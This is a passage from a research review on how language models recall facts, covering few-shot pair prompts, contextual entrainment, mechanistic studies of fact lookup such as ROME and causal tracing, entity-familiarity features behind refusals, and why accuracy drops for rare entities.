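Wu and colleagues used the birth years of Nobel laureates to find out how many pairs a prompt needs. As they added pairs, accuracy rose and depended less on which pairs they had picked. The more accurate models came close to their final level with fewer pairs than the weaker ones, so the team settled on 50, which worked for every model. The team suggests that the stronger models need fewer pairs because they have learned more facts. This makes sense, since a pair can help a model identify the relation only if the model has learned something about the pair's subject.

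On 12 relations and four open models, the subject-object pairs raised the share of facts extracted in the free-text test to 0.61, from 0.45 with human-written prompts and 0.32 with prompts found by a program. In the multiple-choice test, the gain over human-written prompts was smaller, from 0.71 to 0.78, so much of the free-text gain came from showing the model what an answer should look like. Leaving out the words between subject and object probably didn't cause the gain, since accuracy changed little when Wu and colleagues added phrases there for one relation, "original broadcaster". The examples must have produced the rest of the gain by making the question clearer. The prompts did not contain the answers, so apart from some lucky guesses, the additional correct answers came from facts the models already stored.

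The full test covered 49 open models, 50 relations and 20,000 facts. Larger models mostly did better. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 74% on the multiple-choice test, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 85%. Models fine-tuned for chat almost always scored lower than their base versions, and the base versions also got right most of the facts that the chat models did. Wu and colleagues conclude that this fine-tuning reduces the knowledge one can extract. Some of the loss may occur because a model trained for conversation is worse at continuing a bare list, in which case the model could still contain the facts.

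If a model completes "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin", it links Germany to Berlin as it links France to Paris. Wu and colleagues note that this answer doesn't show whether the model connects the relation with the word "capital" or could name the city where the German parliament sits.

### Unknown and incorrect examples

A bad example can be unknown, meaning the model has never learned about its subject, or incorrect, meaning it gives a false answer for a subject the model does know. Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with Peter Grünberg, a German physicist born in 1939. The table shows the birth year that Llama 2 7B gave for him after different examples. Prompts that used sentences, such as "Albert Einstein was born in 1879", had two examples each, and the longer lists of bare pairs had four.

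| Examples before "Peter Grünberg" | Sentences | Bare pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1939 | not shown |
| One correct | not shown | 2007 |
| Several correct | 1939 | 1939 |
| All or mostly incorrect | 1939 | 2007 |
| All unknown | 1939 | 2022 |

The sentence prompts include the words "was born in", which make the question clear, so even false examples did no harm. The bare pairs lack those words, so the model can infer the question only from the examples. Its answer of 2007 is the year Grünberg shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, so it had apparently retrieved a true fact about him, but for the wrong relation. When the examples were placeholders such as "Author-3" with plausible years, nothing in the prompt indicated which kind of year was wanted, and the model answered 2022.

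These are single answers from one model, but Wu and colleagues also ran a larger test. They gave Mistral-7B, another open model, a list of 200 laureates with their birth years, and measured the probability it assigned to each year given the list so far. The average probability levelled off at about 0.85. They then replaced 40 of the 200 pairs, either scattered through the list or in one block.

When the 40 replacements were invented people with invented birth years, the model gave those years a probability close to zero, but its predictions for the real laureates around them hardly changed. When the replacements were real laureates with altered birth years, the model gave considerably lower probabilities to the correct years nearby, whether the altered examples were scattered or in a block.

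The Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues may explain why. For an invented person, a year like 1931 is about as likely under "birth year" as under some other relation that yields years, so the pair hardly changes the odds. A false year for Einstein is very unlikely under "birth year", so it is evidence against the right relation. Some loss of confidence is reasonable. If a fifth of the answers in a list are false, the next one may be false too, and a well-calibrated model should lower a probability of 0.85 to about 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68.

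This also explains why unknown examples misled the model about Grünberg but did little harm in the long list, which, unlike the short one, still had 160 real laureates to establish the relation. A prompt for completing a list of obscure entities should therefore include some famous ones among its examples. If every example is obscure, the model may be uncertain about which relation to complete, as well as about the answer.

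In *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question about prompts that contain real questions. They used three sets of questions that can have several correct answers. Each prompt had five examples for which the model could give all, about half, or none of the correct answers. The scores below combine the share of the model's answers that were correct with the share of the correct answers that it found.

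| Questions and model | Unknown | Half-known | Known |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 2 13B | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 20.3 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| QAMPARI, Llama 2 13B | 10.9 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| QAMPARI, GPT-3.5 | 14.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| QUEST, Llama 2 13B | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| QUEST, GPT-3.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

Half-known examples did best every time, but never by more than 1.5 points. Known examples beat unknown ones in four cases out of six. Lee and colleagues state in their summary that unknown examples lower performance, possibly by encouraging the model to make things up, but these results don't consistently show a drop. Their second test gives clearer evidence. They kept the example questions fixed and gave only one of the possible answers to each. Scores tended to rise when the model gave that answer a higher probability, as with a famous president instead of a forgotten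 one.

In both studies, a prompt could contain unknown examples without much harm as long as something else made the question clear. The wording made it clear in Lee and colleagues' prompts, and the known pairs made it clear in the long list of laureates. The studies define "unknown" differently. Wu and colleagues invented people about whom the model could have no stored facts. Lee and colleagues used real questions that the model had answered wrongly, so the model may have assigned a higher probability to a different answer. If a model has stored Koror as the capital of Palau, the true pair "Palau Ngerulmud" conflicts with the stored answer, as an incorrect example would. This might be why Lee and colleagues' unknown examples sometimes hurt, though neither study tested it.

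Every example in both studies also has an answer, so the prompts show the model that it should always give one. Prompts can include examples answered with "I don't know", but whether a model can tell when it is guessing is a separate question.

### When an example pulls the answer toward itself

Examples can also change the answer in a way that has nothing to do with the task. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a model gives a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, and called this contextual entrainment. They measured it in logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities:

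Δ = logit(token | context and question) − logit(token | question)

If a token's logit rises by Δ, its odds against any token whose logit stays the same grow by a factor of e^Δ. The effect occurred even when the context was one random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about the color of mangoes. Words like this usually start with a tiny probability, which can grow 10 to 100 times. False statements have a stronger effect than true ones.

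In small and medium models, the effect of a false statement shrinks as the model gets larger, while the effect of a random word grows. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the boost from a false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" fell from 9.69 logits to 2.30, and the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

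Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how a statement in the context affects whole answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 79.4% of questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" correctly without context. One true statement about another entity, such as "Paris is part of France", cut this to 44.7%, and a false statement about the same entity, such as "Tokyo is part of France", cut it to 22.4%. The instruction-tuned version lost less accuracy, falling from 79.2% to 73.0% after a true statement and 55.3% after a false one. Copying may not explain all of the loss. The base version of Gemma-2 9B dropped to 7.6% after a true statement but only to 29.3% after a false one, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form.

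In the models where they looked for the cause, Liu and Chu could halve the effect by disabling 2 to 4% of the attention heads. They found less improvement with model size than Kukreja and colleagues did. In newer models, the pull of a repeated false statement grew slightly as the models got larger.

A single statement before a question is close to a prompt with one example, so these results show the pull toward the example's object at its strongest. In a longer list, each example has a different object, which probably spreads the pull over many names. A preceding statement can also make the question clearer. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B favored "love" and "football", but after a sentence about the main language of Russia, it favored "Spanish".

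Rare entities should be more susceptible to the pull of names in the prompt, because a weakly stored answer is easier to outweigh. Suppose a name gains 2 logits from appearing in the prompt, which multiplies its odds against the stored answer by about 7.4. If the stored answer starts with a probability of 0.9 and the name with 0.01, the odds in favor of the stored answer fall from 90 to 1 to about 12 to 1. If they start with 0.2 and 0.05, the odds shift from 4 to 1 in favor of the stored answer to nearly 2 to 1 in favor of the name. These numbers are invented, and the experiments varied the context and the size of the model but not the popularity of the subjects.

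### What examples can't supply

Examples can therefore show a model which question to answer and in what form, and they can make it more or less likely to give a particular answer. For most factual relations, they can't supply the answer for a new subject, because facts about other subjects don't determine it. A model can't work out one person's birth year from the correct birth years of 199 other people. The message task and the fruit graph don't contradict this, because their prompts contained the information the model needed, which was samples of each person's style in the first and the layout of the graph in the second.

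The limit only applies when the examples are unrelated to the missing fact. If a prompt lists villages in one valley with their districts, the next village is probably in the same district or a neighboring one, and a model can guess this even if it has never seen the village's name. Fifty birth years of Nobel laureates also show roughly which period the next one should fall in. Such clues can raise a score by narrowing the guesses, especially when there are few possible answers.

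Another exception is an answer that the model can work out from the subject's name. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) found that the answer is part of the subject's name in 12% of the LAMA facts they examined, as in "Apple Watch" or "Fiat Multipla". For the relation "manufacturer", the figure was 81%. Here the examples could teach the model to copy the brand from the product's name, which would work even for a product it has never encountered.

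Guesses based on people's names are less reliable. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. When Poerner and colleagues removed the questions with helpful names, the smaller BERT model's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) therefore distinguishes between exact recall, shortcuts such as guessing from a person's name, and plain guesswork. A model that has stored nothing about a person can still use the name as a shortcut, and for a rare entity it may have little other information to use.

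## How does the model look up the answer, and what happens when the entity is unfamiliar?

Once a model has inferred the relation, it still has to find the object. Researchers have traced this lookup in some detail for familiar subjects, mostly in small open models and on facts the models get right. They have done much less work on subjects the models have barely seen, so part of the explanation for failures is inferred.

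### Looking up a familiar fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-J and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They describe three steps. In the early layers, the model adds information about the subject to the vector at the last token of the subject's name. Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to pick the matching attribute out of the subject's vector and bring it to the last token, where the model predicts the answer.

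Geva and colleagues observed the first step by translating the subject's vector into words at each layer. They measured what share of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Before the first layer, the share was 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J, based on the average of the vectors for the name's tokens. In the upper layers it was close to 50%. For Ferruccio Busoni, an Italian composer and pianist, GPT-J's top tokens included "music", "piano" and "composition".

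Most of this information comes from the feed-forward layers, the small networks that work on each token separately. When Geva and colleagues set these networks' output to zero in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2, the share of related words fell by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention heads instead lowered it by less than 30%.

The other two steps were tested by blocking the last token from drawing on chosen earlier tokens over a few neighboring layers. Blocking the words that express the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the relation words had its effect in earlier layers, which suggests that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

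The attention heads extract the answer from the subject's vector rather than just copying the vector. Just before the third step, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th among the tokens that the vector points to. In 68% of the prompts, it then ranked first in the output of the attention heads in at least one layer of GPT-2. It ranked first in the output of at least one feed-forward layer in 31% of the prompts, so those layers sometimes extract the answer as well.

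Unlike these sentences, the prompt that opens this report, "France Paris, Spain Madrid, Germany", has no words between the subject and the answer, so the model has to use the vector at "Germany" both to gather facts about Germany and to produce "Berlin". The model gets the relation from the examples, through a function vector, rather than from words like "is owned by". The three steps probably still apply, but the last one no longer has to move the answer from one token to another.

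### Do the feed-forward layers hold the facts?

The idea that feed-forward layers store facts owes much to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and gives "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, so the model no longer gives that answer. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal vector to its value from the first run. They then measure how much of the answer's lost probability comes back, as Todd and colleagues do in their search for function vector heads.

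Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the feed-forward layers' contributions at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

They then tried to change facts by editing a feed-forward layer, with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats one of the layer's matrices, W, as a memory in which a key k, standing for the subject, retrieves a value v, standing for what the model has stored about it, so that Wk = v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" and changes the matrix to

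Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying Ŵ by the subject's key k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C describes how keys are usually distributed, and including it minimizes the disturbance to other facts. On a standard set of 10,000 edits, GPT-2 gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

ROME's edits don't work better in the layers where causal tracing finds a fact, which is evidence against the idea that ROME works because it edits the place where the fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. At layer 6, the one ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the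 tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked almost perfectly in every layer they tested except the last.

An edit can therefore override a fact from a layer that doesn't store it, so ROME's success is weak evidence of where facts are stored. Causal tracing provides separate evidence, and Hase and colleagues still consider it a reasonable way to locate information. But they found that many individual facts trace to layers well outside the range that the averages suggest.

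Later work finds the same average pattern in some models but not others. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing results in Gemma-2 2B, where the feed-forward layers matter most, relative to attention, between layers 3 and 10. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen-based models store facts more in their attention layers. Even in the GPT models, some facts seem to be stored in the attention heads. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose parameters link the subject to the answer.

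### Relations that are close to linear

Much of what a transformer computes is highly nonlinear, but for some relations the path from the enriched subject to the answer is simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximate it with one formula per relation:

LRE(s) = βW_r s + b_r

Here s is the subject's vector at a middle layer, and the result approximates the final vector from which the model predicts the object. The matrix W_r and the vector b_r belong to the relation r and are the same for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues obtained them from eight examples by measuring how the final vector changes when the subject's vector changes slightly. The constant β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for this method's underestimate of the change.

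Hernandez and colleagues tried the formula on 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J gets right. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the same answer as GPT-J for most subjects. It did much worse when applied to the name's vector from before the first layer, so the early layers have to add information about the subject first. The formula almost never worked for "company CEO", although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that relations whose answers are names of people or companies have too many possible answers for a single linear step.

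One test used the bare list "LeBron James basketball, Roger Federer tennis, Lionel Messi". When the words "plays the sport of" followed each name, the formula worked on GPT-J's subject vectors up to about layer 17 and then failed, perhaps because the vector at the name had switched to predicting the next word. In the bare list, the next word is the answer, and the formula kept working in the later layers. This supports the idea that the subject's vector itself turns into the answer in such a list.

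The formula can also reveal a fact that the model does not output. After a prompt that twice states that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J nearly always repeats "Oslo". Over 11,891 prompts of this kind, GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time, but the formula, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. The model can therefore give a false answer even when the first step of the lookup succeeded.

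### An unfamiliar name in the same steps

Suppose a prompt asks for the birthplace of Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The name comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models process familiar and unfamiliar names.

In the first step, the early layers have no facts about this person to add, but they still produce an output. In ROME's simplified picture, a feed-forward layer multiplies a key by a matrix. If the key for the new name is a mixture of two keys that the layer has stored, the output is the same mixture of their values:

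W(0.6k₁ + 0.4k₂) = 0.6v₁ + 0.4v₂

So the vector for Wilson Brown could pick up attributes of other people called Wilson or Brown, such as being American. This is an inference, because real feed-forward layers are not linear and the tracing experiments covered only facts that the models had learned. But one of Geva and colleagues' examples may show this kind of mixing. GPT-2's top words for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, were "Indonesia", "Buddhist" and "Thailand", with both "Bangkok" and "Jakarta" further down.

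An unfamiliar subject should have little effect on the second step, since the signal for the relation depends little on which subject comes last. In the third step, however, the subject's vector contains no specific birthplace for the attention heads to extract. Geva and colleagues approximated this with familiar subjects. They gave the later attention layers the subject's vector from an early layer, before the model had added most of the information about the subject, and the share of prompts in which attention extracted the answer fell by up to half.

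Ferrando and colleagues studied the third step using names that really were unfamiliar. In Gemma 2 2B, the heads that extract attributes gave less weight to the subject's name when the model could not answer questions about that subject. They also cite Yu and colleagues, who traced false answers either to early layers adding too little information about the subject or to upper layers failing to extract the right attribute.

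The linear formula suggests what the model outputs instead. If s̄ is the average vector of many subjects, then

βW_r s + b_r = (βW_r s̄ + b_r) + βW_r(s − s̄)

The part in brackets is the same for every subject, and only the second part varies. If the early layers add little that distinguishes Wilson Brown from other subjects, the second part is small and the answer is close to the one for an average subject. This is also an inference, because Hernandez and colleagues did not test the formula on unfamiliar subjects.

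*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) provides more direct evidence for such a default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's own models. When the model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, two pathways support the word "basketball". One starts from Michael Jordan, and the other starts from the word "sport" and favors the names of sports in general. When the name is unfamiliar, only the general pathway remains. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without conversation formatting, the model continued with "Pickleball".

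### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

A chat model asked the same question about Michael Batkin may decline to answer, so something inside it must distinguish him from Michael Jordan. To find such a signal, Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's vector x as a sum of directions dⱼ from a large learned set:

x ≈ Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ + b

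Most of the numbers aⱼ are zero for any one vector, so each direction tends to stand for something specific.

The team asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then scored each direction by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names, or the reverse. The best directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. The direction for unknown names in Gemma 2 2B responded to Wilson Brown, "Michael Joordan" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

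These directions affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the "unknown" direction to the vector at the name and at the tokens that end the question, the model declined to answer nearly every time. When they removed the direction from the model's parameters, it declined much less often. Adding the "known" direction had a smaller effect overall, but it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown. Adding the "unknown" direction to a familiar name also changed the lookup, making the extraction heads give the name less weight.

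Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline to answer. That training therefore seems to use a signal that was already there. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also large, with the added vector about twice as long as the one it was added to.

Anthropic's study describes how such a signal could lead a model to decline. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of features representing "can't answer" is active by default whenever the text is formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names also seem to be active by default when a name appears. A familiar name like Michael Jordan activates features for known entities and known answers, which switch both groups off. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for an unfamiliar name,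 Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

The account is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names should have made the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan, but it did not, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. A bare list given to a base model also lacks the conversation format that turns on the default, which may be one reason such a prompt almost always gets an answer.

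The mechanism can misfire because it responds to the name rather than the particular fact being asked about. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when Anthropic's researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer that question too.

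A model's familiarity with a name doesn't guarantee that its stored facts are right. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Gemma 2 2B places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when the prompt is in Arabic, even though its signals for known entities still work.

Moderately well-known entities may therefore be riskier than obscure ones, at least in chat models that can decline to answer. An invented name leaves the default refusal in place, but a name like Palau is familiar enough to switch it off even if the model has stored little about the country's capital. Ferrando and colleagues' definition allows for this, because it counts an entity as known once the model gets two attributes right, even if it gets a third wrong.

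### Where the wrong answers come from

If the model does answer, it often gives a name that is a common answer for the relation. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed this in BERT-large by building a version of the LAMA test in which every possible answer to a relation is correct equally often. The five most frequent correct answers to a relation covered 8% of its questions on average, but BERT's five most frequent predictions covered 52%. BERT's accuracy was 16.5% on this version, compared with 30.4% on the original test, where a few answers are correct much more often than the rest.

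When Cao and colleagues hid the subject and left only the words for the relation, BERT's predictions stayed similar. Their correlation with the predictions made with the subject was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. BERT's choice of Rome as the birthplace of Conti, the composer from Florence, is probably a guess based on the relation alone. Adding a solved example made BERT better at giving the right type of answer, but it moved the correct answer up or down at random in the ranking of candidates of that type.

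A prompt can score well just because the model's usual guesses for it match the test answers. For the relation "work location", the prompt "x used to work in y" scored 11%, while "x was born in y" scored 40%, even though it is about birthplace.

The model may also guess from the subject's name. Poerner and colleagues asked BERT for the native language of several French-speaking actors, and it answered "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, "Albanian" for Orane Demazis and "English" for Annick Alane. To check that the spelling was to blame, they replaced each name with a vector learned from the person's Wikipedia page and the links around it. BERT then answered "French" for all of them. Its score on questions where the name doesn't give away the answer also rose, from 20.2% to 28.2%. The language model was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from replacing the written name with information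 about the person.

A cue of this kind is available from the start of the lookup because the pieces of the name are the input to the first layer. It may also affect the answer for a famous person, but in that case the early layers can add facts that outweigh it.

A third source of wrong answers is confusion with better-known, related entities. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, coined the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases in which one part of a question outweighs another. Their follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), includes an example from DeepSeek-V3. When asked who wrote a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", the model named Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws, because the words "scaling laws" outweighed the rest of the title.

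To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial statements that come in pairs. Both kinds of statement share most of their tokens, but a small difference, x_A or x_B, decides whether the right continuation is A or B. The training text contains m statements of the common kind A for every n of the rare kind B. Overshadowing means that the model answers A when the prompt contains x_B, and its rate is

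R = P(A | shared tokens, x_B) / P(A | shared tokens, x_A)

They found that R grows with the logarithm of the imbalance P = m/n:

R = α log(P / P_c)

where α and P_c are constants. Each doubling of the imbalance therefore adds the same amount to R, whether from 5:1 to 10:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1. The law can hold only over a limited range, because R can't keep growing forever. Within the range they tested, curves fitted to the artificial data predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences to within 8% on average. Every training statement was true, so false training data can't explain these errors.

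R also grew with model size and when the shared tokens made up more of the prompt. Larger models still score better on factual questions. R measures only how often a common fact displaces a rare one in a model trained on a small artificial dataset. In ordinary training, larger models also store more facts, which can more than make up for the increased displacement.

"Koror" would fit this pattern, since text about Palau mentions Koror far more often than Ngerulmud. Only the relation "capital" distinguishes the two answers, and a list of bare pairs does not state it. Even if the model had inferred the relation correctly and had seen the name Ngerulmud, it could still answer "Koror" because of that name's strong link to Palau.

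Some overshadowed answers are recoverable. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the full question X with those for a version X′ that leaves out the neglected words, and scored each candidate answer y by

log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

This method favors answers that depend on the neglected words over answers that would be likely even without them. On one set of overshadowed questions, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% without further training, so the model had given the right answer some probability in many of the cases it got wrong.

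## How much does accuracy fall for rare entities?

If common facts crowd out rare ones, models should be less accurate on rarer facts. Two papers from late 2022 measured this. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues) compared accuracy with the number of training documents about a fact. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues) compared it with the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Most later studies also use some measure of popularity. The models tested in 2022 are obsolete, and some of the conclusions no longer hold.

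### Counting the documents behind a fact

For each question, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find these documents in 2.1 terabytes of text, they used a program that links names to entries in a database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. They then tested models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with four solved examples in each prompt.

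A document can mention both names without stating the fact. The team read one such document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. So only about three in ten "relevant documents" may give the answer.

The largest model they tested was BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters. It correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose on average by roughly ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents.

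Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer. Both counts were correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. So accuracy seems to depend on how often the subject and answer appear together in the training text, and a little-known fact about a famous person can be as hard to recall as a fact about an obscure person. This may be why Petroni and colleagues found that BERT did no better on subjects with many mentions.

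The wording of questions about rare facts does not explain why models get them wrong more often. The team looked at how well human annotators answered the Natural Questions with the Wikipedia text in front of them, and the annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

The team also tested whether the number of relevant documents in the training data causes the difference in accuracy. They trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web pages, and a second on a reduced version of C4. To reduce it, they sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the collection. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few relevant documents, so the deletion made little difference there. The second model did significantly worse than the first on questions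 that originally had many. It had also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, so the missing documents may not explain the whole drop.

### Does a bigger model help?

Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models did better on rare facts, but that the gains came slowly. For Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models closely followed

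accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀ N

where N is the number of parameters and a and b are constants. The fit accounts for 98% of the variance. By extending the line, they estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on these questions.

This number is very uncertain. The BLOOM models range from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, so the estimate extends the line almost seven powers of ten beyond the largest one. The estimate also depends heavily on the target accuracy. If a tenfold increase in size adds two points, for example, lowering the target by six points reduces the required size by a factor of 1,000. The paper's introduction gives a much smaller figure, 10¹⁵ parameters, for "competitive" accuracy.

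Kandpal and colleagues also expected only small gains from training on a text collection five times as large. Different collections tend to cover the same facts. Across five collections, the document counts for TriviaQA questions had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

Mallen and colleagues were more pessimistic about model size. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by drawing fact triples at random from Wikidata for 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They turned the triples into questions with one handwritten template per relation and recorded the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page. An answer counts as correct if it contains any object Wikidata lists for that subject and relation.

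The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and whether GPT-3 answered correctly was roughly 0.4. If the questions were split into a more popular half and a less popular half, a correlation of 0.4 with that split, at 35% overall accuracy, would correspond to 54% correct in the popular half and 16% in the other. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters the correlation was only about 0.1, since accuracy can't fall much for rare subjects when it is already low for popular ones.

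On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Most of the improvement with size came from subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models can reliably remember facts about less popular subjects than smaller models can, but that no model of a practical size would do so for most rare subjects.

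They suggest that earlier studies found larger gains because the questions in those studies were mostly about popular subjects. Natural Questions contains questions that people really asked, whereas PopQA includes facts that perhaps nobody has ever looked up. Kandpal and colleagues count a fact with 50 relevant documents as rare, but many facts in Wikidata probably have far fewer.

### Relations that a model can guess

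The fall in accuracy also depends on the relation. In PopQA, accuracy on "director" rose clearly with the popularity of the film, but accuracy on "country" was high even for unpopular subjects. Mallen and colleagues suspect that models often guess the country from the subject's name, as BERT did with native languages. If a relation has few possible answers, a model can also give the most common one, such as red for "color".

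A simple formula shows how guessing hides the effect of popularity. If a model has stored a share k of the facts and guesses the rest with a success rate of g, its accuracy is

A = k + (1 − k) × g

Suppose a model has stored 60% of the facts about popular subjects and 10% of those about rare ones, and guesses the rest. For "country", where a guess succeeds perhaps 50% of the time, its accuracy would be 80% on popular subjects and 55% on rare ones. For "director", where a guess succeeds perhaps 1% of the time, it would be 60% and 11%. The gap is twice as large for "director", even though the model has stored the same share of facts for both relations.

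PopQA includes easily guessed relations such as "country", "sport" and "color", and a correct guess scores the same as a recalled fact. The scores of 15 to 19% on unpopular subjects therefore probably overstate how many of those facts the models had stored.

### Wrong answers and no answers

Accuracy can fall because a model gives more wrong answers or because it declines to answer more often. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted these separately in *Head-to-Tail*. They divided entities into three tiers by popularity, each with a third of the total. For the film database IMDb, where they measured popularity by votes, the top tier has 767 titles, the middle one 4,113 and the bottom one about 7.5 million. They wrote around 18,000 questions about films, books, academic research and general topics, with about the same number for each tier. Each prompt included two example questions with answers,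 one of which was "unsure".

The table shows the results in percent. The last column gives the share of attempted questions that the model answered incorrectly.

| Model and tier | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, popular | 40.3 | 23.3 | 36.4 | 37 |
| GPT-4, middle | 33.4 | 19.7 | 46.9 | 37 |
| GPT-4, rare | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 46 |
| Llama 2 70B, popular | 16.2 | 30.3 | 53.5 | 65 |
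| Llama 2 70B, middle | 13.2 | 33.0 | 53.8 | 71 |
| Llama 2 70B, rare | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 | 86 |

Accuracy fell by more than half in both models. GPT-4 declined to answer much more often when the entity was rare, so it gave fewer wrong answers in total. Llama 2 declined about equally often in every tier, so its wrong answers rose by nearly as much as its accuracy fell.

Some of GPT-4's errors look like the ones described above. It attributed Stuart Woods's 1996 book *Choke* to Chuck Palahniuk, presumably because Palahniuk wrote a better-known novel with the same title. It called TJ Singh, who works in visual effects, an actor, which is a common profession for people in a film database.

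Even on the most popular tenth of the top tier, GPT-4 answered only 46% of the questions correctly. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that a famous subject isn't enough to make a question easy, since many of the questions ask about minor details.

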